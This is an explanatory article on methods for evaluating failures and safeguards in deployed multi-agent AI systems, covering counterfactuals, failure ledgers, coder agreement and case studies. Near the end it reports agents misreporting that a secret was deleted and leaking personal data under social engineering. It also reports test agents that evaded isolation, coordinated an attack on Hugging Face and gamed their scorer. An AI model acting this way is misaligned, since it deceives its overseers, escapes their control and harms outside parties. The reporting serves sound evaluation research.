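# Evaluating deployed multi-agent AI systems: case studies of one system, before-and-after comparisons and controlled designs

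## What is measured and compared in a deployed system of agents

A deployed multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that do real work and affect one another through messages, shared files, memory or tools. Its operators want to know how often it fails and whether adding safeguards makes it fail less often. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from organisations that each monitor one system and add safeguards as failures occur.

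A hypothetical software team has twelve agents working on one shared file store. In one bad week, the team logs nine failures, mostly cases of one agent overwriting another's work. The team then adds a check that rejects a write if the agent's view of the file is out of date, and logs three failures the following week. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which also lets the agent retry with fresh context.

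The team logged nine failures in one week, added a check, and logged three the next week. It does not know how many failures it would have logged in the second week without the check, so it cannot tell how much the check helped. The agents may have had less work that week, the model provider may have changed something, or people may have looked less carefully for failures. An unusually bad week also tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nothing is changed (regression to the mean).

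### Agents and the channels between them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step, acts on its environment with the tools available and observes the result. The harness is the software that runs this loop, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back. The scaffold is further software that gives the model tools, memory and other services. Replacing any of these parts produces a different agent, even if its name stays the same.

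Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one can change what another does or knows. Twelve agents in sealed environments are twelve single-agent systems, and an evaluator can study them one at a time. In conversations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that few organisations connected agents on purpose. The exceptions were coding tools that start their own worker agents, and office agents that can interact through shared documents, calendars or codebases. An organisation may therefore be running a multi-agent system without having planned to.

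Agents can interfere with each other through shared files. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an agent that reads a utility file and starts writing a program that calls one of its functions. While the model is still generating, a second agent renames the function. Both agents complete their own tasks correctly, but the program is broken. Such collisions are likely because a model takes seconds or minutes to work out a step, while a tool changes a file in milliseconds, so what an agent has read can go out of date while it is still working. Shared tools carry the same risk. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) records a case in which one agent replaced the Git program on a shared machine, and later calls to Git in that run used the replacement.

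Messages can also go out of date. One agent broadcasts a plan, another sends a correction, and a third starts work on the original plan before the correction arrives. When agents share messages but no workspace, the evaluator also has to check statements such as "I fetched it" against the actual state of the machine (*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, 2026).

When one agent hands a task to another, the result depends heavily on the information passed with it. In the tightly limited systems that Reid and colleagues saw, the receiving agent usually got the whole original context, which left little room for misunderstanding. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes the opposite case, in which two agents were given separate files to write without a full description of how the files should fit together. One wrote code that returned file permissions as an integer, and the other wrote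 tests that expected text such as "755".

Memory is the remaining channel: notes from past work that an agent retrieves later, sometimes long after whatever produced them.

These channels affect what an evaluator should count. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) separates failures inside one agent from failures between agents, and the renamed function is a failure between agents. Counting failures agent by agent would show none in that case, although the system plainly failed. Evaluators should therefore measure the whole system over a stretch of work.

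### Safeguards that prevent and safeguards that recover

A safeguard is anything people add to prevent, catch or limit a failure, such as a written rule, an automatic check, a permission limit, a monitor or a human approval step. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure occurs, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences.

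*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes both prevention and recovery in a personal repository that three agent tools edited daily for six weeks. For prevention, a guard script inspected each shell command and blocked destructive ones before they ran. For recovery, a language model searched the documentation each month for statements that had gone out of date, so that somebody could correct them.

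Prevention and recovery controls need different measures. A prevention control should lower the number of failures. A recovery control may leave that number unchanged and still be useful, because each failure does less damage or ends sooner. It can even raise the number of recorded failures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 failures, 35 of which came from two full audits on a single day. Judging the audits by the failure count would mean concluding that they made the system worse.

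A block can prevent harm without stopping the attempts to cause it. In one stress condition in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the model Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82% and completed them at a rate of 41%. An evaluator who records only completed violations will miss how much the system depends on the block, which matters if the block has a gap.

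Safeguards also cause failures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that synchronised the repository in the background to keep agents from editing outdated copies. The timer ran while agents were working, and some of its 197 automatic save-and-restore operations caused file conflicts. Counting only the failures that a safeguard is meant to prevent would miss these conflicts.

### The effect as a difference between two outcomes

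Statisticians define the effect of an intervention through potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the number of failures in a given system and week with the safeguard in place, and Y(0) the number in the same system and the same week without it. The effect is

Y(1) − Y(0),

and a negative value means that the safeguard reduced failures. Only one of these two numbers ever becomes observable. The other is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same system over the same period under the alternative. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) traces the usual name for this difficulty, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", to the statistician Paul Holland.

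It can look as if the team in the example has seen both outcomes, since it ran the same system without the check and then with it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) takes apart the same mistake with a headache. A person who had a headache without aspirin yesterday, and takes aspirin today and recovers, has not observed both potential outcomes. The person before and the person after count as two separate units, each with two potential outcomes, and half of the four are missing. The team's position is the same:

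| | Without the check, Y(0) | With the check, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad week | 9 | not observed |
| Following week | not observed | 3 |

If the missing number for the following week is nine, the check prevented six failures. If it is four, the check prevented one, and if it is two, the check added one. Using the earlier nine for the missing number assumes that the system would otherwise have stayed the same, an assumption the textbook calls "rather strong and fundamentally untestable".

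The definition also assumes that "with the check" always refers to the same check. If the team rewrote the check twice during the week, Y(1) mixes outcomes under three different safeguards. The definition further assumes that the outcome in one unit does not depend on whether another unit has the safeguard. Such dependence, called interference, can easily occur when agents share a file store.

Since nobody can observe the missing outcome, something has to stand in for it, and study designs differ mainly in what they use.

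| Design | What stands in for the missing outcome | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Case study | Nothing | No comparison, so no estimate of the effect |
| Before and after | The same system's past | Nothing else that affects failures changed |
| Replay | An isolated copy without the safeguard | The copy behaves as the live system would |
| Concurrent control | Another instance, in the same period, without the safeguard | The instances are otherwise alike and do not affect each other |

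Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures. For each one, an agent repeated the original task in two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Replay suits a folder of text files very well, but it suits other systems less. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that much of what agents work on, such as production databases and active server clusters, cannot be copied at all. A concurrent control avoids copying live state, but it requires at least two instances, and many organisations have only one.

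### Four questions that evidence may answer

Evidence about failures and safeguards can bear on four different questions:

- Can this failure happen?
- How often does it happen here?
- Did the safeguard reduce it here?
- Would it do so elsewhere?

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Collections of public incidents are a good source of such cases, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates failures that caused harm in the field from those that were only demonstrated. Its entries cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because public reports do not give the amount of work in which the failure could have occurred.

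A statement about frequency needs that amount of work, called the exposure. If the team's agents completed 600 tasks in the bad week and 300 in the following one, the nine failures become 1.5 per hundred tasks and the three become 1 per hundred, a much smaller improvement than the raw counts suggest. Measured frequency also depends on how hard people looked for failures. Out-of-date documentation made up 48 of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 118 failures, or 41%, but only 13 of 83, or 16%, when the day of the two audits is excluded.

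Determining whether the safeguard reduced the failure requires Y(0), the outcome without the safeguard, which even a long and careful record of the system with the safeguard in place does not contain. In the replays, the agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the old failure did not occur in either copy. The newer model may have stopped making the mistake, or the reconstructed task may have lacked whatever triggered it. The copies differed only on the task with outdated counts in the documentation, where the failure occurred in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a split like that about one time in ten.

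Showing that a safeguard would work in other systems requires evidence from those systems or a good account of why the safeguard works. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on a rich record of 22 incident reports from one agent system in continuous use since March 2026, but that record covers only one computer and one human operator. Changing the model within a single system can also affect whether a safeguard is useful. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, two older Claude models put a forbidden punctuation mark into 2 of 12 letters, while a newer Claude model and a Gemini model put it into none of 12. A check for that mark would have found nothing to correct in the newer models' letters in those runs.

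### Why agent systems are hard to evaluate

Ordinary software changes too, and its failures also come in clusters. Three properties make the problem worse with agents.

Identical runs give different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times per configuration on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences remain in how servers process requests. Runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and the agents then pursue different solutions.

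Differences between runs of the same system can look like the effect of a change to it. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) tests a system of agents that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, removing agents one at a time and rerunning the system on 624 patients. The scores changed even though the removed agents act after the ranking and cannot alter it, because each rerun produced a new ranking. The paper concludes that rerunning alone can account for differences of 1 to 2.5 points between single runs. A stable total can also hide variation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs can have nearly the same success rate but different outcomes on many individual tasks.

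For the team with the file store, the missing Y(0) could therefore take more than one value. If the team could repeat the following week five times without the check, it would probably get several different counts. The useful quantity is the difference between the average outcomes with and without the check, and one week of data from each condition gives a poor estimate of it.

Models and prompts also change during the study. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.8 at another, Chutes. Their method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software, but any of these could shift a failure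 rate. The shift can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The operators also change the system. The main rule file in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, then shrank to 1,927 within a day because of a new size limit. A comparison across those weeks meant to evaluate a safeguard would also be comparing different sets of instructions.

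Accumulated memory makes later work depend on earlier work. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory and followed them through a dialogue. Distorted values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over the control, and 80% of the distorted values were still in memory at the end. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other record to draw on and 10 points when it had one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule shapes an agent's later work, which the agent then uses to write a new version of the rule.

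Nine failures in a bad week may therefore come from one wrong note that agents retrieved nine times, which is much weaker evidence of a recurring problem than nine separate mistakes. The effect of repairing memory can also be mistaken for the effect of a safeguard. In the experiments of *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), restoring the corrupted memory suppressed later errors more effectively than correcting only the affected conversation. If the team cleaned up its agents' notes on the day it added the check, either change could have caused the drop from nine failures to three.

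## Keeping a usable record of one running system

An operator with only one system can learn a lot from it if they record what went wrong, how much work the agents did and how hard anyone looked for failures. Such records are scarce. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers and found many controlled evaluations but little evidence from sustained operation. They also describe a problem with Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent delegates searches to subagents. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing, a step-by-step log of each run, to the production system.

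An evaluator has to make several decisions to turn traces into a count of failures, and should make most of them before counting anything.

### The window, the unit and the inclusion rule

The observation window is the period in which failures count. An evaluator who picks the dates after seeing the data can start just before a bad patch or stop just after a good one. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository dates from 28 July 2026, but it received only 17 commits (saved sets of changes) by 8 August, and work then paused for four weeks. The study window therefore opens on 4 September, when the three agent tools got a shared rule file, and closes on 15 October. The ledger lists 118 failures, but a failure rate for the six weeks should use only the 115 that fall inside the window. Of the other three, two happened earlier and one came to light on 19 October during the coding.

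The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one failure. Two documentation audits on 14 October found 38 outdated statements, which Hassanzadeh Aliabadi entered as 35 incidents. *When Errors Become Narratives* reports 22 incidents but at least 28 occasions when an error signal never reached a human in a usable form. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, applied a stricter rule to 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and they added a second fault only if it had arisen independently, which happened in 34 runs. The record of a live system can extend this rule across runs, so that nine failures caused by one wrong note in memory are listed under a single origin.

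*When Errors Become Narratives* includes an incident in its record if it reached production, continued for some time while every automated indicator stayed green, and ended with a full written postmortem. An outsider could apply this rule, although the author expects reasonable observers to differ on two or three cases. The rule also affects the results. Unit tests discovered almost none of the 22 incidents, but the rule excludes failures that the tests had caught. The record also lacks failures that nobody has noticed yet.

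Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rule is broader and requires every repeatable agent failure to be logged with its fix. The count leaves out mistakes that the author corrected in chat without logging them, and nobody measured how many failures the keyword search of the logs missed. Because the recording rules differ so much, comparing 118 failures in six weeks with 22 incidents in eight weeks doesn't show which system is more reliable.

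### A codebook that somebody else could apply

A codebook is a set of written rules for sorting incidents into categories. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's codebook has ten categories, including stale documentation, wrong facts stated by an agent, and destructive or risky actions.

Gaps in a codebook usually show only when it is used. Wang and colleagues tested the first version of theirs, a four-page document with 38 fields, on 20 runs and found 14 places where the options did not fit the trace, such as when the final answer was right but the process had failed. The annotators, separate instances of the language model Claude, also disagreed about how to classify faults, so the codebook now has a short decision tree. It classes a fault as fabrication if the agent asserted something it had never observed, as an integration fault if the agent misread or dropped something in its input, and as a decision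 fault if the agent had adequate information and still chose wrongly. Every entry that names a step must point to a line in the trace so that readers can look it up.

A missing category does more harm than a vague one, because coders will put the incident in another category. Wang and colleagues took most of their runs from Who&When, a public collection in which human labellers had named the agent responsible for each failure. A text search showed that in 26 of the 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labellers had to name an agent, and in 21 of the 25 they named one other than the coordinator. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's codebook has a class for runtime and provider failures, which contains 14 of the 118 cases.

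An evaluator can sort incidents by where the failure occurred or by its mechanism, meaning how it came about. *When Errors Become Narratives* first sorted incidents by the job or file that failed, then dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. Sorting by mechanism is usually better for evaluating safeguards, since a safeguard acts on a mechanism wherever it occurs.

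### Exposure and dated changes

The 912 commits in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's window give a rate of 12.6 failures per hundred commits. At least 319 of those commits came from the timer that synchronised the repository automatically, and excluding them raises the rate to about 20. Neither number is a failure rate per task, because one task can produce several commits and an agent can state a wrong fact without committing anything. Operators who want a rate per task have to log tasks from the start.

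For accidents caused by dangerous commands, the number of such commands that agents attempted is a more useful denominator than the number of commits, because a month without an accident is little evidence of safety if agents attempted nothing dangerous. In logs of 74 sessions, the repository's guard script blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletion commands and all four attempts to overwrite shared history by force.

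The record also needs a date for every change to models, prompts, tools and safeguards. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi could take most of these dates from version control, and a logging policy required a reason for each fix. The evaluator's choice of files to track also matters. The main rule file shrank after a size limit was introduced, but many rules had moved into other files. Total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days, fell to 11,877 after a manual clean-up and rose to 15,122 by the end.

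During updates to Claude Research, according to Ge and colleagues, the developers ran the old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic gradually so that agents could finish their work. The date of a failure does not identify the version that produced it when versions overlap like this, so each run should be recorded with its own version details. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) applies the same idea to scoring by recording, for each scored interaction, the policy and body of evidence in force at the time.

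A safeguard may also be installed but not work. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, 67 automatic checks executed empty strings for months and passed every time. The operators discovered this when they deliberately broke something that a new check should have caught, and the check still passed. A change log should therefore record the date when someone last saw each safeguard stop a planted violation. In the same system, diagnostic tools returned empty output because the operating system was silently denying them access to files, and the log listed this output as normal. A usable record distinguishes between a tool that found nothing and one that could not read the files.

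### Coding twice, and Cohen's kappa

Sorting incidents takes judgement, so two coders should do it, the second without seeing the first one's labels. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study, both coders were language models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 extracted and coded the incidents, and Claude Opus 5.5 then coded them again. They agreed on the category of 85 of the 117 incidents that both coded (73%), and on the type of fix for 108 (92%).

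Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two coders who both put most incidents into the same category will often agree even if they hardly read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two coders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. For each category, the evaluator multiplies the share of items one coder assigned to it by the share the other coder did, then adds the products to get p_e. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

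Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports a kappa of 0.65 for category and 0.89 for type of fix. The coders agreed on category 72.6% of the time, which with a kappa of 0.65 implies a chance agreement of about 22%. They therefore achieved about two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance, since (0.726 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) is about 0.65. A widely used scale labels this "substantial", but Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* that such cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Where the coders disagreed is more informative. Of their 32 disagreements on category, 18 involved the catch-all class "other" and only 5 were between stale documentation and wrong facts.

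Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Kowalska and colleagues used data from two examiners who judged from the left eye whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. They then rebalanced the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, without changing the seven disagreements.

| | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Both examiners said yes | 52 | 27 |
| Both examiners said no | 1 | 26 |
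| Examiners disagreed | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.77 |

When coders decide whether each conversation contains a failure and most do not, one answer is rare, as in the original data. A low kappa may then reflect the rarity of failures as much as careless coding. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each answer. For "no", the rare answer in the original data, agreement is twice the number of joint "no" ratings, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements: 2 / (2 + 7), or 22%. For "yes" it is 94%. If an evaluator publishes the full table of both coders' labels, readers can calculate all of these figures.

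Kappa also assumes that the cases are independent. Two eyes of the same dog are not independent, and neither are 35 outdated statements from the same repository on the same day. Treating them as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

High agreement does not show that the labels are correct. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between raters, from validity, which is a rater's agreement with a gold standard. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's second coder worked from the first coder's summaries, so anything missing from a summary could mislead both. The author resolved every disagreement and then checked 30 entries by hand, all of which matched the incident descriptions. Giving the second coder the raw logs and having someone outside the project code a sample would make the procedure stronger.

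Wang and colleagues have no figure for agreement with human coders. As an outside check, they compared the step at which each fault began with the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. The two coincided in 40 of 88 runs and were within one step of each other in 52. A fault can begin before the decisive step, because an agent can act on a wrong belief well after forming it. In 11 runs the fault began after the decisive step, which conflicts with the labels, and Wang and colleagues checked all of these by hand.

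### How detection effort changes the counts

Detection effort means how hard people looked for failures in a given period, and with what instrument. The audit day of 14 October accounted for 35 of the 48 stale-documentation failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger, making that class by far the largest. Excluding that day, the class ranks fourth, behind wrong facts, runtime failures and the miscellaneous class.

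Neither ranking is quite right. The statements had gone out of date before the audits, so leaving the day out discards real failures, while keeping it counts several weeks of failures in a single week. The ledger gives the date somebody first saw each failure. Adding the date the failure began, which is often available from version control, would place it in the period where it arose. *When Errors Become Narratives* reports the time between start and discovery, which ranged from 13 hours to 60 days.

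Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also measured how much a single audit finds. The author froze a copy of the repository with 47 known outdated statements and had three models audit it three times each, using the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about 23 of the 47 on average, Claude Opus 5.5 about 19 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 12. An operator who replaced Haiku with Sonnet would have recorded almost twice as many failures in the same documents. Repeating the audit also raised the count, to 30 for the three Sonnet runs combined. The other two models found 5 of the 17 statements that Sonnet missed, and no run found the remaining 12.

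Even these figures may overstate how well the audits work, since an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47 errors. Planted errors overstate it more, as Sonnet found 80% of the 20 errors the author had inserted, compared with 50% of the real ones. Wrong schedules and dead file paths were easy to spot because another file contradicted them, but the audits missed most of the inaccurate descriptions of what a script did.

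### A census of working conversations

The effort put into detecting failures matters even more when a language model reads the whole archive. Takase's *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) is a self-published field report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business, where about a dozen agent roles, covering areas such as site engineering, security and customer relationships, share a working directory and a set of documents. Between February and July 2026 the business recorded about 4,000 working conversations. AI workers read them, extracted every failure that somebody or something had caught, and labelled each by whether the agent had the relevant rule in its context.

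The filtered arm covered conversations that a keyword search had flagged as likely to contain corrections. The census arm covered all the rest, to check whether the filter had distorted the result.

| | Filtered arm | Census arm |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 764 | 3,302 |
| Failures found | 795 | 1,118 |
| Failures per 100 conversations | 104 | 34 |
| No relevant rule loaded | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Rule loaded without its context | 7.3% | 5.4% |
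| Rule loaded but not recognised as relevant | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| Rule recognised but overridden | 12.1% | 12.7% |

The filter tripled the apparent frequency of failures but hardly changed the proportion of each kind. A study with only the filtered arm would have greatly overestimated how often the agents failed, though its breakdown of the kinds of failure it could detect would have been roughly right.

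Comparing the two arms does not validate the labels, though, because AI workers labelled both. When a stronger model re-graded 141 of the failures labelled "not recognised", it moved about 9% to "overridden" and judged another 13% impossible to settle from the transcript. A separate sweep with stricter rules supported only a coarse distinction between failures that loading more knowledge would fix and those it would not (kappa 0.59). Only 44% of the labels were fully sound when judged against their quoted evidence. Takase withdrew an earlier internal headline of "88% recognition failure" and puts more weight on the coarse result that few failures came from a missing rule.

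The extraction prompt's sensitivity differed by 30–50% between run days several weeks apart, even though its text was identical to the byte. If a team processes its March conversations in April and its June conversations in July, a difference of that size will look like a change in the agents. Takase recommends treating the run day as a blocking factor, which means including conversations from every period under comparison in each day's batch. An unusually sensitive day then raises all the counts together.

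Takase also counted what caught each failure. In 19 cases, the team had again worked out something it had already settled, despite written rules that agents should search the existing documents first. The human caught 14 of these, automatic checks on tool use caught 5, and the written rules caught none. The first version of the report cited this "zero of nineteen" as evidence that written rules do not catch failures.

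A correction added after publication explains why the count cannot show that. Takase had found the nineteen cases by searching the human's messages for corrections. When a written rule works, the agent looks up the earlier result and the human has nothing to correct, so the count could not include such cases. An automatic check, by contrast, leaves a blocked action and a log line each time it works. Takase has since recorded cases outside the study window in which written rules did prevent the mistake. In replays of past failures, the most capable model also repeated fewer of them when the rule was present.

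Takase still kept the original conclusion, arguing that people cannot manage a mechanism they cannot audit. That is a reasonable argument for preferring automatic checks, but it is not evidence that written rules have no effect. To measure their effect, the team would need to record every time a rule applied, including when the agent followed it.

The same selection affects other figures for who catches failures. Takase reports that the human made 57–63% of all catches and treats this share as a measure of how autonomous the system really is. *When Errors Become Narratives* reports that a human reading the output discovered about 70% of the incidents. Both percentages count only the failures that entered a particular record, and both would fall if that record included every failure that safeguards prevented unnoticed.

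### Reference cases and a minimum record

An evaluator can detect changes in a measuring instrument by repeatedly giving it the same cases. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies products whose operators score the output with a language model judge. If the scores fall, either the product or the judge may have changed. Li has the current judge re-score a fixed set of human-scored items, called anchors, at regular intervals. A change in the product cannot affect these items, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

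Li tested the method by switching the judge from one Gemini model to another, and it correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's test accumulates evidence so that the overall risk of a false alarm stays below a set limit, however often the evaluator checks the results. By design, if the alarms for the product and the judge go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, even if the product changed too.

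When a new version of a judge model replaces the old one, comparing their average scores is not enough. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation but kept much of the old ranking. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. Zhang and Yang recommend auditing a new judge with about 200 calls on reference cases before using it. If scores have only shifted up or down, the evaluator can recalibrate. If the order of cases has changed, the old cases need to be rescored. If the judge no longer distinguishes between cases, it should not be used.

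The reference cases for a failure ledger can be past conversations in which people have marked the real failures. Suppose the extraction prompt finds 40 failures in March and 30 in July, but the share of known failures it finds in the reference set drops from 80% to 50%. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives 50 and 60, so failures increased. This correction assumes that there are no false alarms and that new failures are about as hard to find as the known ones. The second assumption is why real past failures are better reference cases than planted errors. Zhang and Yang saw a similar problem with a Gemma model, which looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on their specially assembled reference cases but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool.

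A record that an outsider could audit needs at least the following:

| Part of the record | Contents | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Window, unit of counting, inclusion rule and codebook, each with its date | Whether the rules changed after counting began |
| Exposure log | Tasks, actions and agent-days per period, with attempts at risky actions | Failure rates, and whether the work changed |
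| Change log | Model, prompt, tool and safeguard versions for each run, and the last successful test of each safeguard | Which versions were active when a failure occurred |
| Search log | Date, instrument and coverage of every search for failures, including searches that found nothing or could not run | Whether a higher count reflects a harder search |
| Failure ledger | Start date, discovery date, finder, category, origin and a pointer to the trace | Any single entry |
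| Coding record | Both coders' labels before anyone resolved the disagreements | Kappa, and agreement for each category |
| Reference cases | A fixed set with human labels, re-scored in every period and on every run day | Whether the instrument changed |

Privacy limits how much of this an operator can publish. *When Errors Become Narratives* makes all 22 postmortems public, along with an inventory that traces each number to its source. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi offers other researchers only an anonymised ledger, with study days in place of dates, because the repository holds personal records. An operator in that position can still let an outside reviewer see a random sample of traces on site. The sample should include runs with no entry in the ledger, because a failure in those runs may have gone unrecorded.

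## What the history of one system can and cannot show

The record of one system can show that a failure is possible, how it came about and how often it happened there. Even a perfect record cannot show how common the failure is in other systems. It also cannot show whether a safeguard reduced the failure unless there is evidence of what would have happened without the safeguard.

### One case shows that a failure is possible

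Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six AI agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and lasting memory, and let them run almost any command. The agents communicated with their owners and each other on two private chat servers. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, for example by impersonating other people or inventing urgent deadlines.

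The study describes eleven cases of failure. In one, a researcher asked for the social security number in an email from somebody else's mailbox, and the agent managing the mailbox refused. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the social security number, bank account number and medical details unredacted. The mailbox's owner was fictional, and the researchers had planted the information. In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local mail program and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still in the provider's mailbox.

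Shapira and colleagues argue that showing robustness takes extensive evidence, while showing a vulnerability "requires only a single concrete counterexample". For example, the claim "The agent never gives its owner's bank details to a stranger" covers every request a stranger could make, so even a thousand refusals can't prove it. If the agent discloses the details once, the claim is false, and an operator whose safety argument depends on it has to drop or narrow the claim, however rare such disclosures are.

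A counterexample must have actually happened, so it matters that the owner checked the mailbox instead of relying on the agent's report. It must also fall within the scope of the claim. For example, a disclosure to a stranger does not contradict the claim that an agent is safe when only its owner can message it. A failure in one version of a system also does not contradict a claim about the next version. This limit applies here because Shapira and colleagues upgraded OpenClaw, the open-source framework all six agents ran on, during the study.

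The researchers state that they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and their adversarial setting would not have allowed it. They looked for requests that would cause trouble, and some kept pushing when an agent hesitated. A ratio of failures to attempts would therefore depend as much on their skill and persistence as on the agents' behaviour, and could not be used to estimate how often the agents fail on an ordinary mix of requests. The results also cannot be used to rank the two underlying models, because the four agents running on Kimi K2.5 and the two running on Claude Opus 4.6 were on different servers and faced different attacks. People initiated most of the agents' actions, so there is little evidence about what the agents do when nobody is talking to them. In five further cases the attacks failed, which shows that the agents could resist some requests but not how reliably they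 would do so.

In a much larger case, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository, which they used as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods.

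The investigation shows that agents can get round an intended separation, divide up work and attack an outside target together, but not how often this happens in general. Dividing 1,200 by "tens of thousands" gives a share between about 1% and 6%, and that share describes one series of tests in one week, in which some agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. To estimate how often tests lead to such coordination, an evaluator would have to count all tests, including those without it. Under its agreed scope, the investigation also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

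### Tracing how a failure came about

A single case can also support an account of how a failure happened. In a method political scientists call process tracing, the investigator lists rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left in the record, and looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classifies these tests by what finding or not finding the evidence would show. In a hoop test, the investigator looks for evidence that must be there if the explanation is right, so its absence eliminates the explanation. In a smoking-gun test, the investigator looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain otherwise. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it proves little.

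Suppose a paragraph vanishes from a file that several agents share. An agent may have overwritten it while working from an outdated copy, or a backup program may have restored an old version. If the log shows that no agent wrote to the file after the paragraph was added, the first explanation fails a hoop test. If an agent did write to the file after that, and the agent's version contains both new text and a sentence deleted an hour earlier, an outdated copy is almost the only explanation left, because a restored backup would not contain the new text. Evidence from a trace can overturn an accepted explanation in this way. For instance, the content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found had caused failures that human labellers blamed on particular agents.

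Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the Hugging Face incident broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although the more obvious explanation is that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the passing answer for any task, so they had little need for an answer key. In their recorded reasoning, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer and to disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not built such a check. The agents' activity against Hugging Face fell once the attack had yielded nothing useful about the scorer, but many of their runs also ended at that point, so the drop alone is consistent with both explanations.

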